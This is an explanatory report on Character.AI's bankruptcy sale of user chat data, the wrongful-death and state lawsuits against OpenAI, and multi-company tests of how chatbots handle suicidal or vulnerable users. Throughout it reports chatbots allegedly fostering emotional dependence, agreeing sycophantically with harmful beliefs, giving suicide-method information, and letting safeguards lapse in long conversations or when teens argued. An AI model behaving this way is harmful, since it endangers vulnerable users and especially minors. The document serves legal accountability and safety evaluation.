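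The company sought to sell nearly all of its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court-approved sale notice on its website. In such a sale, creditors seek payment from the proceeds instead of from the buyer. Buyers will usually pay more on those terms, which can benefit creditors. For people harmed by a product, however, the business can continue under a new owner while their claims remain with a company that has little left.

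Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, and for certain legal claims the company held. Disney did not seek the app or the chat histories. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for the app, and Character.AI chose it as the "stalking horse", a bidder whose initial offer sets a minimum price for an auction.

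Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and the contract named neither a parent company nor investors. On 24 November the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, approved the bidder's role on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, as Harrison Dupré reported. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After that disclosure, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and the court's privacy adviser withdrew their objections to the bidder, according to Giella.

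On 23 November, 42 state attorneys general opposed the terms of a sale that would include the chat histories of Character.AI's American users, including minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), they objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could pass the data on without telling them. The records also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users whose conversations it had flagged. The attorneys general also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court, the states and users had not.

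Character.AI's privacy policy had promised users that it did not sell personal information for money. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that bankruptcy should not become a way to avoid consumer-protection law. The company said that the deal was not a data sale and that the chats were moving with the app so that users could keep their accounts and conversations.

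In American bankruptcy cases, when a sale would conflict with the company's own privacy policy, an independent consumer privacy ombudsman advises the judge on the consequences and on possible safeguards. The ombudsman cannot impose conditions, and the judge makes the decision. Congress created the post for all such cases in 2005, partly in response to Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that had tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. The states persuaded the court to order an appointment in Character.AI's case, and Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, identifies the ombudsman as Lucy Thompson, a data-privacy specialist.

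Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The judge had not approved either sale by 5 December, two days before the scheduled hearing. Character.AI expected to complete both sales around the end of December.

### Which commitments survive a sale

The third premise of the argument about blame is that remedies bind only the accused company. Because of Character.AI's bankruptcy, some remedies may stop applying even to its own product, since they bind the company and the product is about to have a new owner.

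The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November is the most detailed public guide to what the buyer would take on. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI gave assurances in the contract about user consent, age checks and minors, but that all of them expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety after that date. The contract also called for a court order that would let the data move without fresh consent, protect the buyer from claims over past conversations and impose no duties the buyer had not agreed to.

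In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for much more, listing nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. None appeared in the standard contract that Character.AI prepared for bidders, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Both documents predate the auction, and the parties may have changed the terms since.

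At least one term appears to have improved. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Excluding children's chats was one of the states' central demands. But the protection depends on knowing which users are children. If the company's age checks missed a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, that account would presumably be transferred with the adult accounts.

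The table shows how each commitment or duty stood on 5 December 2026, with the sale still awaiting approval.

| Commitment or duty | Where it comes from | What happens if the sale closes |
|---|---|---|
| No open-ended chat for under-18s | Character.AI's own policy | The November contract did not require the buyer to keep it; Character.AI says the buyer will maintain its safety standards |
| No sale of personal information for money | Character.AI's privacy policy | The attorneys general say the proposed terms left the buyer free to ignore the policy; the judge can add conditions |
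| Assurances about consent, age checks and minors | The November sale contract | They lapse at closing |
| Liability for past conversations | Injury and consumer-protection law | It stays with the bankrupt company if the judge grants the order that the buyer requested |
| The families' settlements | Private contracts | They bind Character.AI and Google, not the buyer |
| Penalties and orders sought by Kentucky | A lawsuit against Character.AI | Kentucky may need a new case to reach the buyer |
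| Companion-chatbot laws | State statutes | They bind the buyer once it operates a chatbot that the laws cover |

A free-and-clear order might not stop every old claim. General Motors went through a similar sale in 2009, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale order could not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches because the owners had not received proper notice before the sale. Families who do not yet know that a chatbot played a part in a child's death might make a comparable argument, but they would have to litigate it first, probably at great expense.

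Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, but Kentucky, as a state, can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer-protection laws. It must still collect any money through the bankruptcy process, and an order telling Character.AI how to run an app it no longer owns would be of little use. If the buyer repeated the alleged conduct, Kentucky could sue it too, and would have to prove what the new owner had done.

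The statutes are the exception because they apply to whoever offers the product. If the sale closes on 31 December, the new owner will have to obey New York's ban on unsafe companion features for minors when it takes effect the next day, even if the owner has signed no agreement. In a state with no such law, the under-18 restriction could depend largely on whether the buyer is willing to keep it and on the risk of a lawsuit if it does not.

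Character.AI's technology and staff have also spread beyond the company. Google holds rights to the technology from the 2024 deal, Disney is due to receive its own licence, and Shazeer now works at OpenAI. None of them has to follow the restrictions Character.AI placed on its own app.

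## Lawsuits by families and states against OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their accusations resembled Megan Garcia's, but concerned a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users and a company that could afford to defend itself for years.

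### The Raines' allegations

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on 22 October 2025, sets out the family's case most fully. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make users emotionally dependent. They say it used the language of human empathy, agreed with almost anything Adam told it, and kept inviting him to continue. By March 2025, they allege, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with it. They also allege that the chatbot drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to help him write a farewell note.

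Part of the Raines' case is that OpenAI twice changed its written rules in ways that deliberately weakened safety to keep users talking. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. When a user raised mental health, the model was to let the person feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where relevant, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

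The rules the Raines quote also allow a milder reading. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, so they did not clearly require a refusal when a user simply said he felt suicidal. The 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A flat refusal may also not be the safest reply, since someone in crisis may take it as a rejection. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell users in crisis that it is not human and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. The Raines have a stronger case about the replies themselves, because if the chat logs contain what they allege, ChatGPT broke the rules OpenAI had in force at the time.

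The Raines also cite results from OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely each message is to involve self-harm. They say it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. No system ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses to reproduce copyrighted books.

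These numbers matter legally because American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else is liable unless they could have foreseen it. The flags are evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen Adam's suicide, though they don't prove that any employee knew about him. The software also made serious mistakes. It rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph he uploaded at 0%, even though months of messages made its meaning plain. The Raines allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for such patterns and chose not to act on them.

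### Agreeable replies, memory and long conversations

Training a model on people's ratings can make it sycophantic. This is merely annoying in most conversations, but a sycophantic model may confirm a depressed user's belief that his situation is hopeless. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This described a late April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within days. Adam had died two weeks before the update, so the admission is only weak evidence about the version he used.

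ChatGPT's memory could have reinforced the effect. The software saves details that a user mentions and gives them to the model along with later messages, including in new conversations. OpenAI switched the feature on by default. According to the Raines, it recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". This information could have made the system more careful, but they allege that it only made the replies more personal.

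In a post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. This is probably because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of intimate, approving messages, another one is a likely continuation, which can weaken the effect of the safety training.

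OpenAI's tests show how easily a developer can miss this weakness. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test of single questions. Its score fell to 73.5% on conversations with several turns, in a report that OpenAI published in August 2025 with the model's successor, GPT-5. Test conversations are not a random sample of real ones, so this result does not give the failure rate in everyday use. But the perfect score was little evidence of how GPT-4o would behave in the conditions in which Adam used it, and any other developer that tested only single questions could have been misled too.

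### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In November 2025 it contested the claim, arguing that a full reading of the chats showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

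Both sides' counts can be correct. The Raines say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but a message urging Adam to call a hotline would presumably count as a mention. The totals matter less than the replies he received late in the longest conversations, when safeguards could fail, as OpenAI had acknowledged.

OpenAI could be liable even though Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts, because in California a defendant can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in a death, even when there were other causes. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have predicted it, and it is fairly predictable that a lonely teenager would confide in a chatbot that asks about his feelings. The Raines would still have to persuade a jury that a different design would probably have made a difference to their son, and they may not be able to do that with a chat log alone.

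On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in all, though other accounts give 12. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence and legal questions, while each family keeps its own claim. At the start of December 2026, the Raines' case was still part of this proceeding, before Judge Ethan Schulman.

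### The other private suits

In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the coordinated proceeding could grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could take years. In August Schulman appointed the lawyers who would lead it for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the proceeding included 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Other suits are proceeding elsewhere.

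The plaintiffs mostly allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A separate claim is that OpenAI failed to warn users.

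Many of the people involved were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the early suits, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs also argued negligence per se, meaning that OpenAI had broken a safety law and that the violation itself counted as carelessness. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes much the same case against GPT-4o as the Raines' complaint.

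Some of the lawsuits concern harm to people other than the user. One case in state court concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his death, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A stalking victim alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him produce documents about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Another woman sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For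 FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Four individual suits followed in San Francisco the next day. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the group representing them. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

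Another of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias became suicidal. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib says the chatbot convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI had introduced several new safeguards and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before the final conversations, so if the allegations are true, the problem was not confined to that model.

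### What 0.15% of users means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an online encyclopedia article about the case, gives this as 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* gives 700 million users for September 2025, which would lower the figure to 1.05 million people a week.

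The estimate covers conversations in one week. The same person may appear in many weeks, so multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total. It also depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises such conversations. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, mistakes would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The software could also miss people who only hint at what they intend.

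The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Among 800 million people, many would be at risk without a chatbot, and some may use one because they already feel desperate. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or users given different versions.

Altman's own estimate has the same limitation. In a September 2025 interview, he suggested that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He started from roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, like a tenth of the world's population. The Raines treat his estimate as an admission that OpenAI faces an epidemic, but it cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate, because he assumed that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else.

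The 0.15% figure is better evidence of the scale of OpenAI's responsibility. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people that figure represents, 1,200 people would receive one every week.

### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced plans for safeguards that would hold up in long conversations, easier ways to reach emergency services and trusted contacts, and parental controls, according to Gizmodo. The main changes that followed were:

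- 29 September 2025: parental controls. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory.
- 20 January 2026: the start of age prediction, in which software estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings.
- 13 February 2026: the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

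The Raines dismiss the parental controls as cosmetic. Parents have to find and activate them, and a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. The family also claims that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, although OpenAI had said it would send alerts for linked accounts when it detected signs of acute distress. Age prediction addresses part of the criticism because it does not depend on parents turning it on, but it will misjudge some users' ages.

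Retiring GPT-4o was commercially awkward. OpenAI tried to withdraw it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Some had become attached to its warm manner, which the Raines describe as dangerous.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

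### Nine states and British Columbia

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges in an 83-page complaint that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). He also claims that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users are under 13, OpenAI's minimum age. Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

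Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states argue that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety through its non-profit origins, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and an app-store rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some allegations, such as those about poor tax advice and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, have little to do with vulnerable users.

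The states combine these deception claims with a public nuisance claim, an older legal theory that lets a government act against conduct that endangers public health or safety. They seek civil penalties, damages, data deletion and orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them.

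The legal theory behind these cases affects what rivals can learn from them. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a judgment against OpenAI would be less of a threat to a competitor whose chatbot is equally risky but was never advertised as safe. That competitor might conclude that it should promise less. A finding that ChatGPT's design was a public nuisance would be more worrying for a company that uses the same design.

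OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company also said that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. A small number of teenagers could still spend hours a day on it, as Adam allegedly did, and the lawsuits are largely about such users. A better argument for OpenAI may be that the states' examples could all date from before ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

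The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position helps OpenAI as a defendant, but the lawsuits indeed cannot cover the whole industry. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so orders against OpenAI would not cover the products that make up the rest.

### Meta's settlement as a test of reach

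In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Together, the states had more bargaining power than most plaintiffs have. They had already survived Meta's attempt to end the case before trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*.

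Even so, the safety measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Meta had an interest in this, since a rule for everyone would remove the disadvantage of being stricter than its rivals. OpenAI is in a similar position and supported the California law named after Adam Raine.

This weakens the claim that pressure for general rules fades once a company has been punished, because the punished company may start campaigning for them itself. But it may prefer undemanding rules, or rules that only require what it already does, and its rivals can ignore it.

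The many lawsuits against OpenAI have their best chance of creating a standard for all AI developers in a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. If OpenAI won on this point, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company had been careless. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) advises every AI developer to watch the San Francisco cases because of the product question. But a ruling by Schulman, like Judge Conway's in Garcia's case, would not bind other judges, and OpenAI could settle before an appeals court took up the question.

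Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes recent cases in which judges asked whether particular features, such as warnings or default settings, resemble things that product-liability law already covers. A court that takes this approach may not need to classify ChatGPT as a whole. Under this approach, a company can face extensive demands for its internal tests and risk assessments before trial, even if it eventually wins. Competitors may change a feature to avoid the same expense, and documents that become public can help other families sue different companies.

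Plaintiffs could also use OpenAI's safety features as evidence against its competitors. In a design-defect case, a plaintiff often tries to show that a safer design was practical. Now that ChatGPT estimates its users' ages, it is harder for another large operator to argue that age estimation is impractical. But this only helps people who have already been harmed and can afford to sue.

Plaintiffs can also sue several companies at once. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had acted without human control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute as part of the Raines' case. An order against all five companies would cover far more of the market than one against OpenAI alone, but it would not cover smaller developers or those founded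 later.

Stan compares the chatbot suits with those that almost every American state brought against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. In 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states and accepted strict limits on their advertising. Smaller manufacturers had not signed the settlement and could have undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring companies outside it to pay into escrow for each cigarette they sold.

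## Whether rival chatbots had the same faults

The cigarette makers that settled in 1998 all sold much the same product. Chatbots vary more, so the failures at Character.AI and OpenAI may have been specific to those two companies. Researchers have tested this by sending the same messages to several companies' chatbots.

### Single questions about suicide

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a comparison of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues. The researchers asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk (HealthDay, 2025). They asked each question 100 times, because the answers vary, and recorded how often the chatbot answered directly.

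*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such tests, reports that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk questions and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Results were worse for questions between those extremes. ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, 404 Media reported, and Claude also answered some dangerous questions directly. At least one competitor therefore shared a weakness that the Raines allege in ChatGPT.

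The researchers tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adam had used GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o mini. A direct answer is not always harmful, and a single question cannot reproduce months of conversation.

An earlier comparison, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), did include GPT-4o. It had the same three companies' models rate possible replies to a suicidal person in 24 scenarios. All three rated the replies more favourably than experts did. Their error scores, where lower means closer agreement with the experts, were 36.7 for Claude, 45.7 for ChatGPT and 54.5 for Gemini. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, places Claude's performance above that of trained mental-health professionals and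 Gemini's near that of untrained school staff.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

In newer tests, one language model plays the user in a whole conversation with the chatbot, and another marks the transcript against written criteria. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare companion apps with assistants, in the versions available to the public between May and July 2026. The researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation.

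The six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each user had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot while thinking about suicide and ten more while planning it, for a total of 960 conversations. The marking model flagged nine kinds of harmful reply, such as agreeing with a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how often a conversation contained five or more flags.

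| Chatbot | Type | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
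| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

These gaps are large enough to support blaming particular companies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than Character.AI with the same simulated users, so the technology did not make failure on that scale inevitable. But Replika, a direct competitor of Character.AI, did almost as badly, which suggests the problem extends to other companion apps.

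Grok is a general-purpose assistant, but its results resembled those of a companion chatbot. Once the simulated user was planning suicide, every Grok conversation contained at least five flags. Grok's replies showed full awareness of the danger in 85% of conversations, so most of its failures came from how it responded after recognizing the danger.

On Character.AI, "Best Friend" did about as badly as "Bully Cheerleader", although one is meant to be kind and the other hostile. Three characters are a small sample, but the similarity suggests that the faults came more from Character.AI's model or design than from users' descriptions of the characters.

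An OpenAI model graded all the conversations, including those with OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. The simulated users wrote in a Singaporean style that some chatbots may handle better than others. Even the best performers had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors by mid-2026, so its results for teenage users apply only to teenagers whom its age checks miss.

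### Faults common to the industry

Excessive agreement appears in several companies' products. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, with Character.AI and Replika, using transcripts donated by users of the two companion apps. GPT-4.1 offered distressed users more practical support than either app. But when users expressed beliefs, it explicitly agreed several times as often as in other situations.

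In late 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and researchers at Common Sense Media found similar behaviour in Google's and Meta's chatbots. In one conversation, the teen version of Gemini responded enthusiastically to a tester who described signs of psychosis. In another, Meta AI stopped raising a possible eating disorder as soon as the tester denied having one.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) covers ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI running Llama 4, across 13 mental-health conditions. All four generally responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide but did worse in long conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025, so the test is good evidence that its rivals shared it. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered warning signs and at keeping to the subject.

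A year later, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots from a dozen model families in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran each scenario in several versions, in which the teenager might accept help, decline it or argue, and counted a failure if the chatbot broke a criterion in any version.

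Every chatbot failed some of the criteria. Failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the overall rate was 43.3%. These rates are not the share of conversations that went wrong, because one bad version was enough to count as a failure.

Mock and colleagues then repeated the test with a system prompt that stated the user's age and asked for extra care. Every chatbot improved, and the overall failure rate fell to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An operator can therefore reduce some faults with short instructions, whichever developer's model it uses, but correcting those that remain probably requires changing the models.

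Safeguards at most companies also weakened when the simulated teenagers argued with a chatbot's refusal. Without the added prompt, arguing raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Failures rose with more than 80% of the chatbots.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. All 17 chatbots recommended help at the start, usually in their first reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots frequently made no such referral. Nepal's simulated users stated their suicidal thoughts openly,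 which may have made a referral more likely.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after a user refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two successive versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. The chatbots that gave up sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

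Claude models did best in Liao's test but came close to last in this one, while Google's Flash models did badly in Mock's test but did best here. A company could therefore advertise only the test that favored its product. The Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash seldom asked once the subject changed. Persistence is not a simple measure of safety, though, and Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

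Mock's and Nepal's teams accessed the developers' models directly, not through the apps that most people use. An app may add a system prompt or a filter, so their results describe the models better than they describe the products. Liao's team and Common Sense Media used the public versions.

Weak age checks are common too. In the 2025 assessment, only ChatGPT adjusted its replies to the tester's age, while the others said they didn't know it, even when the tester had given it at registration. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults but relies on users to state their age. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Claude did not turn testers away in early 2026 despite substantial evidence that they were teenagers. ChatGPT's age prediction also failed that October, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media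 launched in 2026. Testers told ChatGPT they were 13, but their adult accounts never switched to the teenage version.

Products that people may not think of as chatbots also missed warning signs. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in July that Google's AI search features repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis. Apps sold for therapy were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, although apps that involved licensed professionals did better.

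### Meta's guidelines on children

Garcia's allegations against Character.AI included sexual role-play with a minor. Ten months after she sued, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta's written rules for its own chatbots had permitted something close to that. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, according to the Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

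The document was more than 200 pages long and defined the behaviour that staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

The guidelines are strong evidence of a shared fault because employees had considered the behaviour and allowed it, whereas a bad reply in a test might be a rare accident. They do not show how many children had such conversations, and they described what was acceptable rather than what Meta preferred.

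Later in August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and it limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend their access to the characters, but not to its general assistant. Meta's contractors have since reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*), so Meta may have its own evidence of how its rivals compare.

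A company's past conduct does not always predict how its current models behave. When Mock and colleagues added the prompt for teenagers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate of the 18 chatbots, at 7.5%.

### Faults peculiar to one product

Character.AI's distinctive feature is its catalogue of tens of millions of user-made characters. A teenager could choose one already written as a romantic partner or a therapist, without having to steer an assistant into the role. Closing the catalogue to minors was therefore a suitable remedy for Character.AI, but other companies' chatbots also gave romantic replies. In Mock's test, the 18 models failed the criterion on romantic and sexual boundaries 26% of the time without the added prompt and 5% with it.

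Common Sense Media rated Grok an unacceptable risk in January 2026 because its Kids Mode did not work, explicit material was pervasive and users could instantly share anything on X. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI assessments, acknowledged that "most chatbots have some safety gaps" but called Grok among the worst the group had seen. Liao's results for Grok from a different kind of test several months later also support singling out xAI.

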